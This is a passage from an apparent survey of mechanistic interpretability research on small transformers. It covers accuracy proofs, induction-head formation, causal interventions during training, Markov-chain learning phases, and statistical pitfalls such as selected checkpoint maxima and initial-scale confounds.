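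Stander and colleagues had proposed that each hidden unit tests whether the combined rearrangement moves a certain object to a certain place. If it doesn't, the unit raises the logits of all rearrangements that also don't. Their causal interventions gave results consistent with this explanation. But when Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof, the proof guaranteed a minimum accuracy of only 0% for all 100 of their networks. They also repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true, and the results were again consistent with it. The interventions therefore couldn't show whether the explanation was right.

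Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed explanation, in which the hidden units work together in sets. To test it, they:

1. built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly
2. calculated how far the right answer leads in the idealised network
3. calculated a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones
4. counted the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit

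The idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run is enough for the second step. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The difference in time would be larger for bigger groups, because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but its average lower bound on accuracy was only 50.4% because it guaranteed nothing for about half of them. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks lacked part of the structure that the explanation requires. Among the 55% of networks without visible departures from that structure, the average bound was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore led them to networks they hadn't really understood. They also warn that a poor bound is only weak evidence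 against an explanation, since the proof may rest on unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

### Proofs for language models

Researchers had to design all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how they could instead derive a proof from a crosscoder, a network trained to represent a model's activations across many layers with one shared set of features. Its main experiments use a story-writing model with 33 million parameters.

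The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and then adds its own. If every layer could double an error, an error ten layers before the output could grow 1,024-fold. With current crosscoders, the total is too large to be a useful bound for the full model. The method gives useful bounds only within individual MLP layers.

Some of the error arises because hidden units respond nonlinearly when several features act on them at once. The researchers therefore added a training penalty that encourages one feature to dominate at each unit. Keeping only the strongest feature at every unit in one layer then preserved 63% of the benefit of the crosscoder's full description of that layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. Stronger penalties made the full description less accurate.

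Two other papers from 2026 aim at narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* translates small circuits into logical formulas for a solver. The solver can prove that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on a stated set of inputs, or return an input where they differ. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues calculate whether something observed on one input, such as which tokens get the most attention, also holds for every sufficiently small change to that input.

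### Predicting failures from the mechanism

A good explanation should also help researchers find inputs on which the model fails. In the largest-of-four models, for example, the attention ratio of 3.4 means that on the sequence "50, 49, 49, 49", the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s together get the other 47%. Copying then puts the right answer ahead by only about 1.5 points. Entries in the direct path average about 2.5 points in size, so they could reverse the result. These figures are averages over many models, so they don't prove that any particular model makes this mistake, but researchers can use them to choose which sequences to test first.

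One experiment tested predictions of this kind on attention-only models with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. Each input was a random block of six letters repeated four times. One model had two layers, and another had a single layer with modified keys that let it use information about the preceding token, as an induction head does.

The weights showed that the direct path lowers the logit of the current letter in both models. This usually helps, since a random letter follows itself only one time in 26. The experimenter therefore expected higher loss on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC. On such blocks the average loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31 in the one-layer model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in the two-layer model.

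The prediction was right, but the direct path may not be the only cause. In AABBCC, the letter A comes before both A and B, so matching earlier occurrences of A gives a head two different continuations. The block ABACBC would be a useful control because each of its letters also has two continuations, but none appears twice in a row. A much lower loss on this block would be better evidence that the direct path is responsible.

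A second prediction concerned a difference between the models. Their attention patterns suggested that the two-layer model copies from the first place where a letter occurred, while the one-layer model prefers more recent occurrences. To test this, the experimenter gave both models two different blocks in a row, as in XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured the loss on two possible continuations:

| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
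|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first block | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Repeats the second block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Both models preferred the predicted continuation, although the one-layer model did so only slightly. This is stronger evidence than the result with doubled letters, because the models had similar losses on ordinary inputs and nobody could have predicted such different behaviour from those losses alone.

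### A checklist for claims of full explanation

To judge whether researchers have fully explained a model, a reader can go through these steps in order:

1. Establish which model, inputs and outputs the claim covers. "Fully understood" may only mean that someone has listed all the paths.
2. Check that the paths add up to the logits. Count any correction term as unexplained.
3. Find out what the researchers held fixed. If they froze the attention patterns, they still have to explain why the heads attend where they do.
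4. Count the numbers that a reader must look up to use the explanation. If there are as many as the model has parameters, it is closer to a list than an explanation.
5. Ablate everything that the explanation treats as unimportant, with averages first and worst-case values if possible. If the explanation is a pruned circuit, also check that its parts behave as they do in the original model.
6. Run the same tests on a model for which the explanation is known to be false. If the results look similar, the tests are weak evidence.
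7. Repeat the analysis on models trained with other seeds, and look closely at those that don't fit.
8. Use the explanation to predict a failure on new inputs, preferably where a rival explanation predicts something else. Compare the model's accuracy with the best that the input allows, since some errors are unavoidable.

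## Using paths to explain what training did

An explanation of a finished model can be fully correct without explaining why training produced that model rather than another that predicts equally well. To find out, researchers have to change the training and compare the resulting models. Tiny transformers suit this work because researchers can feasibly repeat a training run dozens of times and know which path to change.

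### What a causal claim about training says

A causal claim about training is about what a model would have learned if a path had been missing, fixed or supplied from the start. A path is missing if no setting of the weights lets information flow along it. It is fixed if the researcher sets its activity to a chosen value at every training step while the rest of the model trains. It is supplied if the architecture already provides what the path would otherwise have to learn.

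The basic test of a change to training compares two runs with the same seed, data and number of steps, only one of which includes the change. The outcome can be the final loss, the mechanism in the finished model, or the step at which a behaviour first appears. Ablation instead changes a finished model, so the other components have no chance to learn a substitute. In a changed training run, they have the whole run to learn one, and every weight may end up different. Ablation can therefore show that the finished model uses a path, but not that having the path during training caused the model to turn out as it did.

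*What needs to go right for an induction head?* contains a clear case where the two comparisons disagree. Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models with eight heads in the second layer. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model must give that character's label. Labels are random in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. Accuracy first stayed at about 50% because the model had learned only to choose between the two labels in the input. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

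In the finished model, removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues trained again from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, the model still learned the task whichever head they kept, but more slowly. Having all eight heads therefore sped up learning, which removing single heads from the finished model did not show.

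Early in training, the first layer's heads reduced the loss through their direct route to the output. By the end, cutting that route changed accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so an analysis of the last checkpoint alone would not have shown that the route once mattered.

### Three ways to intervene, and what to compare them with

Researchers can change the architecture, hold activity fixed during training, or change the data. Each intervention needs its own control:

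| Intervention | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a path in the architecture | Keys that include the preceding token | The unmodified model, trained on the same data |
| Hold a path's activity fixed | Forcing a head to attend to the previous token | An unclamped run with the same seed, and a clamp on a component that shouldn't matter |
| Change the data | Resampling one state in each sequence | Data that differ only in the statistic under test |

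The first two designs come from experiments on induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed them, and their in-context learning never improved much.

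The predictions changed as induction heads would change them. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All of this evidence is still correlational. Olsson and colleagues suggested another possible explanation, that the models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. They also measured large models at only 15 points during training, so two changes could easily seem to coincide.

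They therefore changed the architecture so that keys contain information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. In the "smeared key" model, each head mixes its key at position j with its key at the position before:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. One layer is now enough for an induction head. If induction heads drive the improvement, it should appear in one-layer models and might come earlier in deeper ones, and both happened.

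The one-layer result is evidence against the idea that learning to combine layers was the real cause, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. However, it doesn't show that induction heads were the cause, because smeared keys help any mechanism that uses the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, but warned that bigger models may have additional mechanisms or may change mechanisms later in training.

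Singh and colleagues developed the second design, which they call clamping. They compare it to optogenetics, a technique for switching neurons on and off with light. Their software can replace any activation with a chosen value at every training step and still compute the correct gradients for all other weights. For example, a researcher could force a first-layer head to attend to the previous token from the first step onwards. If accuracy then jumped much earlier, the time the head normally takes to learn this would explain part of the delay.

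With such clamps, they identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the sudden jump. One of them copies the label to the output. Earlier work had often assumed this copying was easy and focused on how the head finds the right token.

Gradual changes can look sudden if performance depends on the product of three strengths. When each strength is at 20%, the product is 0.8%. At 50% it is 12.5%, and at 90% it is about 73%. Most of the improvement comes late, even if each strength grows at a constant rate.

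Clamping gives the rest of the network a perfect signal while the network's other weights are still random, which never happens in an ordinary training run. The result shows how quickly the other parts can learn once one part is in place, but it is little evidence of how that part forms.

Changing the data does not change the architecture, but a single change often alters several statistics at once. The next study uses all three kinds of intervention, and its data are simple enough that the researchers can calculate most of what each change does.

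### One model and four ways to predict

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* is the source of the 15 and 23 connections mentioned in the discussion of path expansion. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained small transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew K random tables before training and kept them fixed. Every training sequence comes from one of these K chains, and the model has to predict each next state without being told which chain produced the sequence.

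The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. These sizes imply about 91,000 weights. Training used sequences of 256 states.

A model can solve this task by generalising, which means estimating probabilities from the sequence alone, or by memorising, which means working out which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalling its table. Either way, it can use only how often each state occurs, or also which state follows which. This gives four strategies, and the researchers derived the ideal predictions of each:

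| Phase | Basis of the prediction | Circuit found in the model |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | How often each state has occurred | The first head averages over the sequence, and the first MLP layer turns the average into logits |
| G₂ | What has followed the current state so far | An induction head that averages over all earlier matches |
| M₁ | A memorised table, identified by state frequencies | The first head averages, and both MLP layers use the average and the current state to recall the table |
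| M₂ | A memorised table, identified by transitions | The first MLP layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second head averages the codes, and the second MLP layer recalls the table |

Suppose the current state is A, which has occurred 20 times before and was followed by B 12 times. The ideal G₂ prediction adds one to each of the 10 counts to avoid zeros, so B gets (12 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 43%. If B made up 15 of the 100 states so far, the G₁ prediction is (15 + 1)/(100 + 10), or 15%. The memorising strategies would give B the exact probability in the table if they had identified the right chain.

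Memorising needs less evidence from each sequence, but it works only for chains in the training set. With 128 chains, the ideal M₂ strategy comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while G₂ needs around 10,000 to do as well.

Which phases a model passes through depends on K, the number of chains. All models start in G₁. With few chains, they move to M₁ and then gradually to M₂. With more than about 94, they jump from G₁ to G₂ and then slowly drift into M₂. Above a second threshold, estimated at about 7,000, they should stay in G₂ permanently.

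The researchers traced the circuits by mean-ablating one connection at a time and keeping those with a normalised importance above 0.25. Then they ablated all the other connections together and tried adding and removing single connections, which led to small corrections in three of the four circuits. In G₂, the second head's queries, keys and values mostly come through the first MLP layer, although a textbook induction head doesn't need an MLP layer.

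M₂ does need the first MLP layer. The sequences ABABABAB and AAAABBBB contain the same number of As and Bs, but every A in the first is followed by B, while only one of the four As in the second is. If the code for a pair were a sum of one part for each state, averaging would give almost the same result for both sequences, whereas a nonlinear code keeps the difference.

To check this account, Gibson, Cui and Reddy took the second head's output on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from another. The model then used the first chain's table to predict from the second sequence's current state. They call this output a task vector because the later layer uses it to determine which chain applies.

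The account is less complete for larger K. With 64 and 128 chains, the traced M₂ circuit reproduced the model's predictions poorly, and many more connections were necessary. The researchers attribute this to extra dependencies that arise above the first threshold, but that doesn't quite fit the 64-chain model, because the threshold is 94. Swapping task vectors still worked in both models, so the general structure is better supported than the exact list of connections.

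These tests all use finished checkpoints. They establish which paths each phase uses, but explaining the order of the phases requires interventions during training. The simplest intervention is to remove the second layer. Without it, both phases that use transitions disappeared, as expected from the circuits.

Forcing the second head to attend equally to all positions rules out an induction head. More surprisingly, all four phases still appeared when the stream had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold a full ten-by-ten table. The second MLP layer could then read the transition probabilities from the task vector. Ablation would show that an ordinary G₂ model depends on its induction head, but a wide enough model trained without that path can learn to generalise another way.

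### Why the first threshold depends on speed

At the first threshold, the model either forms an induction head and enters G₂ or starts memorising. Gibson, Cui and Reddy argue that the outcome depends on which circuit becomes useful sooner. The number of chains, K, hardly affects how long the model takes to reach G₂, but memorising takes longer as K increases.

Their argument treats the prediction as a weighted mixture:

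prediction = g · (prediction of circuit a) + (1 − g) · (prediction of circuit b)

Training raises g whenever circuit a gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit b does. The gradient reaching circuit b is multiplied by 1 − g, so it shrinks as g grows. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A small early lead for one circuit can therefore suppress the other, even if the other would have been better after full training.

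The outcome near the threshold is close to all or nothing. With 94 chains and 64 seeds, some models formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Because two runs near a threshold can differ completely due to the seed, testing an intervention there requires many seeds both with and without it.

The researchers tested the explanation with two interventions. The first slowed the learning of the induction head. Whenever the first head attended to the previous state, the researchers left the attention weight unchanged in the model's calculation but reduced its gradient to a tenth of its normal value. They also allowed ten times as many training steps. The model could still represent everything it could before, but the threshold roughly doubled.

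The second made memorising easier by telling the second MLP layer which chain had produced the sequence. This raised the threshold about tenfold. In separate runs with small and large K, each intervention changed the speed of the circuit it was aimed at and had little effect on the other. (These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent, while the main model used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps.)

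The reduced gradient alone is enough to show that learning speed affects the threshold, because it changes only how the model learns. Giving the model the chain's identity is less clear evidence, because it also removes the need to infer that identity, so memorising can reach a lower loss as well as reach it sooner. Part of the tenfold increase may come from the lower loss.

Changing K is a less specific intervention because it also changes how often each chain is repeated. The researchers made each smaller set of chains part of the larger ones to keep the comparison tidy. But with 128 sequences per step, training for 10,000 steps uses each chain about 13,600 times when K is 94 and 1,250 times when K is 1,024. This drop in repetition is presumably one reason why memorising slows down as K grows.

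### Why the second threshold may depend on capacity

The evidence for the second threshold is weaker, since nobody can observe that a model will never memorise. Its loss keeps falling slowly, and it might enter M₂ after a longer run. Gibson, Cui and Reddy instead measured the time between the start of G₂ and the first sign of memorising. They found that it grew with K roughly as

time ∝ 1/(K₂ − K)²

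where K₂ is the second threshold. The fit puts K₂ at about 7,000. A second estimate extrapolates the share of chains that a model eventually memorises and reaches zero at about 5,000. The two agree reasonably well, but both are extrapolations from fitted curves.

To find out what sets the limit, the researchers built a smaller model with only the parts needed for M₂. It receives pairs of neighbouring states directly and averages their codes. Making the encoder deeper hardly changed the threshold, but removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered it by a factor of ten. The threshold also rose steeply with the number of dimensions in the task vector.

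These interventions on the architecture support the view that recalling thousands of tables is harder than recognising which one applies. But they were made on the smaller model, so the claim that the same limit sets K₂ in the full transformer depends on the similarity between the two models.

### Why longer sequences delay the induction head

Gibson, Cui and Reddy derived a mathematical theory of the jump from G₁ to G₂. They removed the MLP layers and used the fact that all ten states are statistically alike. Nothing in training then distinguishes one state from another, so whole tables of weights reduce to single numbers, leaving eight parameters besides the weights for relative position. The researchers didn't force the tables to keep this symmetry during training, but the entries that should have been equal did grow together.

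The prediction in this reduced model is a weighted sum over the four paths: the direct path (which repeats the current state), one path through each head, and one through both. At the start of training, both heads attend equally to everything, so every path through a head measures how often each state has occurred. The direct path is a poor predictor, and its weight quickly falls to zero. The other three paths then share the weight equally, which is the G₁ plateau.

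To leave the plateau, the model has to increase both δ, the first head's preference for the previous state, and β, the second head's tendency to match the current state with what the first head wrote. An induction head needs both. If they helped only through their product βδ, the gradient on each would be zero when both are zero, so neither would grow. Training might also go the wrong way and make both negative, since their product would still be positive.

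In the theory, two small biases push them in the right direction, and one comes from the data. In a random chain with ten states, the chance of being in the same state again two steps later is 10.8% on average, slightly above the 10% of a uniform guess, mainly because a chain that tends to stay in the same state may do so twice. Attending a little more to the previous state therefore improves the prediction of the next one, and δ grows.

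This benefit comes through the path that uses only the first head, a path that has no weight in the finished G₂ solution. Removing it from the finished reduced model would change nothing, although according to the theory it gives δ its main initial push. Whether a finished model uses a path and whether that path helped training produce the model therefore need separate tests.

The second bias makes β grow. If state B often follows A, then A is slightly over-represented in the first head's average at positions where B occurs. The second head can use this faint signal before the first head has learned to attend to the previous state. The effect is strongest near the beginning of the sequence, where the averages cover few states. For a sequence of length N, the two growth rates are approximately

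rate of β ∝ log N / N

rate of δ ∝ 1/N

Both numbers grow slowly at first. Once they are near one, the softmax in the attention heads makes the loss fall steeply, so the change looks abrupt. Since β grows faster, it determines the timing, and the induction head should form after a time proportional to N/log N. This applies when the model predicts only the last state of each sequence. If it predicts every state, as in ordinary language-model training, the time should be proportional to N/(log N)². Going from 256 to 1,024 states would then multiply the formation time by about 3.2 when the model predicts only the last state, and by about 2.6 when it predicts every state.

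Gibson, Cui and Reddy tested the first bias by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence after generating it. This removed the tendency to return after two steps but left the longer-range statistics intact. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to training time, while δ now grew with the square of training time, because it could not grow until β had grown. A test like this is much more specific than training on different chains, because the theory predicts what should change and what should stay the same.

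The law for sequence length also held in the reduced model. The researchers then tried transformers with learned embeddings, queries, keys and values and an MLP layer before the output:

| Position encoding | Optimiser | Effect of sequence length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned relative positions | Stochastic gradient descent | Consistent with both laws |
| Learned relative positions | AdamW | Nearly constant formation time when the model predicts every state |
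| Rotary encoding | AdamW | Neither law holds |

The researchers found the four phases in a model that uses rotary encoding and AdamW, the combination in the last row, so the law doesn't describe the model that motivated it. The effect of AdamW makes sense because AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If longer sequences shrink all the gradients by the same factor, that factor cancels. Rotary encoding makes position and content share weights, which the theory doesn't cover.

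Even the agreement in the first row is less exact than it sounds, because the fitted curves have a free scale and a free starting value, and each point averages only three seeds. The growth of δ also depends on the initial size of the attention weights. When they started large, δ grew roughly with the square of time even in the unmodified data, and when they started very small, the simple growth laws failed. The explanation of how weak biases can start an induction head has good support in the reduced model, but its numerical prediction holds only for some ways of training a transformer.

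### Watching a model in two dimensions

Another way to study training is to make the model small enough to draw. In *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with two-dimensional embeddings. Every token, position and intermediate result is then a point in the plane, so a video can show how they all move during training.

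The task is to add the first five of twelve numbers and give the remainder after division by 2 or 3. The model adds each token's vector to its position's vector and scales the result to length one, so each input becomes a point on a circle. The points closest to the query vector's direction get the most attention. A matrix transforms the points before the model averages them, and an MLP layer converts the average into an answer.

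In the ideal solution, the five relevant positions move to one place and the seven irrelevant ones to another, where they get no attention. The order of the five numbers then no longer matters. If the numbers are all 0 or 1, there are 32 possible beginnings but only six possible averages, one for each count of 1s. With the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the 243 beginnings reduce to 21 averages. The MLP layer only has to assign an answer to each average, which is much easier than handling every sequence separately.

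*A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* examines the same task and calls attention circuits of this kind "clustering heads." It shows that gradient descent can produce them and reports that they emerge naturally during training. The model learns in two stages, first arranging its internal points and then fitting the final classifier to them.

Both studies also trace some loss spikes, which are sudden increases in the loss during training, to normalisation. When a vector is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its direction, and normalisation then passes the reversed vector to the next layer at full length. For example, normalisation scales (0.01, 0) to (1, 0). If a training step subtracts 0.02 from the first coordinate, the vector becomes (−0.01, 0), which scales to (−1, 0). The same step would hardly move a vector of length one.

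The videos make this explanation more convincing than a loss curve could, because they show which points jumped, but they don't establish that normalisation caused a particular spike. To show that, a researcher would restart training from a checkpoint just before the spike, use the same batches of data, and change only the normalisation or the step size. Odonnat and colleagues propose ways to reduce the spikes, and similar comparisons would test both the proposals and the explanation.

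### Measures that only observe

Most measures of training are observational too. An induction score, for example, measures how much attention a head gives to the right token at each checkpoint. A more abstract measure, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many different weight settings compute the same function. The settings near the trained weights whose loss is at most ε higher form a region of weight space. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient.

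For a single weight w whose best value is zero, a loss of w² gives λ = ½, and a loss of w⁴ gives λ = ¼. The second loss is flatter around its minimum, so more values of w are almost as good as the best one. A refined version of the measure varies the weights of only one component, such as an attention head, or calculates the loss on only one kind of text. Measuring each head separately gives it its own curve over training, and a bend in the curve can show that the head has begun to specialise.

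The refined coefficient is useful for finding changes that nobody expected because, unlike an induction score, it doesn't require the researcher to know what to look for. But it is no better at separating cause from coincidence. If one head's curve bends just as in-context learning improves, the head may have caused the improvement, or both may follow from a change elsewhere, as Olsson and colleagues suggested. To test whether the improvement depends on the head, a researcher could hold the head at its earlier activity from that checkpoint onwards and repeat the run with several seeds.

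## How causal claims go wrong when everything can be enumerated

Testing a model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but it doesn't explain why one design learns better than another. For example, the first version of Ootani's study, from July 2026, explained why some ways of feeding facts into transformers with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters work better than others. The revised version withdraws that explanation, along with a finding about an ability that seemed to appear early in training and then vanish.

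### The best score an input allows

The larger of Ootani's two main worlds contains a left and a right object, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, giving 4⁴ = 256 states. To answer a question such as "shape of right", a model must connect the attribute to the correct object, which is called binding. There are four question types, one for each combination of attribute and object. Ootani trained one-layer models on three types and tested them on all 256 queries of the fourth.

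The facts about the two objects reach the model by one of five routes:

| Route | What the model receives | Linear readability | Final accuracy on the unseen question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A description in words | – | 22.7% |
| Separate tables | Each of the four facts, looked up in its own table | 100% | 19.8% |
| One matrix | 16 zeros and ones, multiplied by a single matrix | 100% | 21.5% |
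| Light mixing | 16 numbers that blend the facts, multiplied by a single matrix | 95% | 22.4% |
| Heavy mixing | 8 numbers that blend the facts more strongly, multiplied by a single matrix | 58% | 14.6% |

Readability here means how often a linear classifier can recover one of the facts from the raw input. Guessing would give 25%.

To calculate the best accuracy an input allows, Ootani groups the test queries whose inputs are identical and gives each group its most common answer. No model can do better, because a model can't respond differently to identical inputs. A model that receives only the question "shape of right" can't tell the 256 states apart, and each shape is correct in 64 of them, so its ceiling is 25%. All five routes give every state its own input, so their ceiling is 100%. (Gross and colleagues' proofs work the other way round and give a lower bound for one trained model.)

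A ceiling of 100% means the input determines the answer, but a model may still be unable to learn that answer from its training data. In another of Ootani's tasks, the model has to name the next value in a fixed cycle, such as the next colour. Ootani left 30% of these steps out of training, and final accuracy on the omitted steps was between 0% and 5.8%. Suppose the missing step is from red to blue. Blue comes only after red, so it is never the correct answer to "next colour" in training, and a model that learns which answers occur will avoid blue. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't learn a rule. Ootani also cautions that a world with only three visible steps per attribute may not reward learning one.

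The ceiling also doesn't mean that the input is easy to decode. With heavy mixing, the ceiling is still 100%, but a small neural network trained to recover the facts reached only 56%, no better than the linear classifier.

### The results that survived

No route led to lasting success on the unseen question type. Averaged over 20 seeds, final accuracy was at or below the 25% expected from guessing. Ootani also tried some of the routes with models of up to 153,000 parameters and with learning rates across a tenfold range, and their accuracy was still no better than guessing. Since training covered three of the four question types, a model could reach a low loss by memorising the answers. The result therefore applies to training in which memorising is enough, and doesn't show that small transformers can't learn binding.

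A score near 25% can also come from a consistent mistake. A model that always names the left object's shape when asked about the right one would be correct in the 64 states where the two shapes match, so it would score exactly 25%. To find out which object the models used, Ootani changed one shape at a time. With the one-matrix route, the answer followed the left object's shape in 86% of cases and the right object's in 22%. A linear classifier could still recover the right object's shape from the final residual stream 95% of the time, so the information was present even though the answer depended mainly on the left object.

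Ootani attributes the scores below 25% to this mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always named the left shape would still score 25%. Models that score lower must also fail in some states where the shapes match.

Ootani then moved 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the unseen question type into training and tested on the rest. Heavy mixing did worst, with accuracy averaging 14.7 percentage points below the one-matrix route across the four amounts. To check that this wasn't just because heavy mixing uses 8 numbers instead of 16, Ootani compared four codes of 16 numbers each. With 20% of those questions in training, accuracy was 93% for the most readable code and 67%, 57% and 34% for the others, in decreasing order of readability.

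This is good evidence that a hard-to-read input slows learning, but the problem may not be specific to binding. In the experiment with no training examples of the fourth type, the heavy-mixing models reached only 88.5% on the three question types they had trained on, while the other models learned those almost perfectly.

### Two names for the same function

The first version also reported that separate tables learned more slowly than one matrix. Over 20 paired seeds, accuracy averaged 47.0% with separate tables and 52.7% with one matrix (p = 0.002). Ootani attributed the difference to the shared matrix learning from all question types and transferring what it learns to a new one, which separate tables can't do.

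The algebra rules this explanation out. The input to the matrix contains four ones, one for each fact, and twelve zeros. Multiplying it by the matrix simply adds up the four columns at the positions of the ones:

state vector = column for left colour + column for left shape + column for right colour + column for right shape

With separate tables, the model adds four rows, one from each table. Each column of the matrix belongs to one value of one fact, just as each row of a table does. So the "shared" matrix shares only a bias of 24 numbers, which is why it has 408 parameters and the tables have 384. Adding the bias to every row of one table makes the tables compute exactly the same function as the matrix. The tables also learn from every question type, because the model receives the whole state whatever the question is.

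Ootani chose the one-matrix design to separate sharing from other differences, and its input matrix was the same size as the one for light mixing. But similar parameter counts don't show that two designs differ in the way their names suggest. A researcher can check whether they do before training by trying to convert the weights of one design into equivalent weights for the other. If the conversion always works in both directions, the two designs can represent the same functions. Any difference in results must then come from how training proceeds, for example from the initial weights.

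### How the initial scale created a gap

In this experiment, the gap came from the initial weights. The model added the state vector to the embedding of every token in the question, and layer normalisation then rescaled the sum. At the start of training, the state vector from the separate tables was 1.59 times as large as the token and position signal it was added to, compared with 0.20 to 0.40 times for the other injected codes.

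If the two signals are unrelated, their squared lengths approximately add. With a ratio of 1.59, the question makes up 1/(1 + 1.59²), or about 28%, of the squared length that reaches the first layer. With ratios between 0.20 and 0.40, it makes up 86% to 96%. So the models with separate tables started with a much weaker signal about what the question was.

Ootani tested this in two ways. Starting the tables at a smaller scale raised their accuracy by 4.3 points over 70 seeds. In the other test, the state vector had its own position in the sequence, so it no longer competed with the question for a share of the same normalised vector. Attention could still bring the state to the place where the model gives its answer. Ootani repeated the few-example experiment with 20 seeds, paired with the original runs:

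| Route | State added to every token | State at its own position |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tables | 47.0% | 51.9% |
| One matrix | 52.7% | 51.2% |
| Light mixing | 52.3% | 48.7% |
| Heavy mixing | 38.0% | 36.6% |

The advantage of one matrix over separate tables fell from 5.7 points to −0.6 (95% interval −4.5 to 3.3). Most of the change came from the tables, which improved by 4.9 points. Accuracy over all four question types stayed within about 2 points of its earlier value for every route, so the new arrangement hadn't simply made learning harder. The 14.7-point disadvantage of heavy mixing didn't change.

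A separate position is also an arbitrary choice, and Ootani doesn't claim it is the correct one. The order of the readable routes depends on this choice, so a researcher who compares input pathways should treat the injection site as part of the experiment and measure the size of each injected signal before the first training step.

### Why every seed has a peak

The other withdrawn finding was about performance on the unseen question type early in training. According to the first version, models with the text route briefly reached 35.8% before falling to 22.7%. Ootani interpreted this as a short phase in which the models combined attributes with objects.

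Each run included about 100 evaluations. For the peak column, Ootani took the highest score from each seed and then averaged these maxima over 20 seeds. Suppose a model has no special phase and its accuracy varies randomly around 25% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 100 independent evaluations would average about 32.5%. Averaging the 20 seeds at each step before taking the highest point would give about 26.7%. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbours, which would usually reduce the inflation but not eliminate it.

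Exhaustive testing can't prevent the problem, because the luck comes from the choice of checkpoint. In the example, 32.5% is the model's exact accuracy on all 256 queries at that checkpoint.

The first version used models that received only the question as a control for lucky maxima. Their accuracy was perfectly flat because such a model gives the same answer to all 256 queries, so it can only score 25%, or 0% if its answer isn't a shape. This doesn't rule out noise, since a score that can barely vary can't show how much picking the maximum would inflate one that does. A better control would be a model whose accuracy changes about as much between checkpoints but has no reason to rise.

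For the main results, Ootani used the average over the last 10% of evaluations, which doesn't depend on where the highest score occurs. This converged score is the right measure for claims about what a model ends up learning. It can't detect an ability that appears and then disappears, so claims about temporary abilities need a different test.

### Telling a temporary ability from a lucky checkpoint

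Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, report larger changes in a model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Three of eight tests of language structure reached a peak between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in all five seeds:

| Test | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
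| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

If each seed's fall is measured from that seed's own peak, a fall in every seed is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a run can never end above its maximum. The size of the fall is more informative, because random variation between checkpoints would have to be very large to produce a drop of 50 points. Choosing the peak may still exaggerate the drop.

Li and Sreedhar also looked for a mechanism behind the end-of-sentence result. In two further seeds, they patched activations between the peak and final checkpoints of the same run. The first three blocks mattered most, with effects of 38.3 points in one seed (z = 2.85) and 23.3 in the other (z = 1.83, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The most important head differed between the seeds, but that doesn't by itself imply a different mechanism, since head numbering within a layer is arbitrary.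 Removing certain heads from the final model had opposite effects on different tests, which is evidence that those heads had not simply deteriorated. Li and Sreedhar present the result as a source of hypotheses, based on models at one small scale.

The clearest way to avoid a selected maximum is to choose the checkpoint with one set of data and measure the effect with another. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did this for a temporary dip in accuracy in the Pythia language models. It used the full-sentence version of the task that Adhikari simplified, in which one name appears twice and the other is the right continuation, and compared the models' scores for the two names. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing, while loss on ordinary text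 kept improving.

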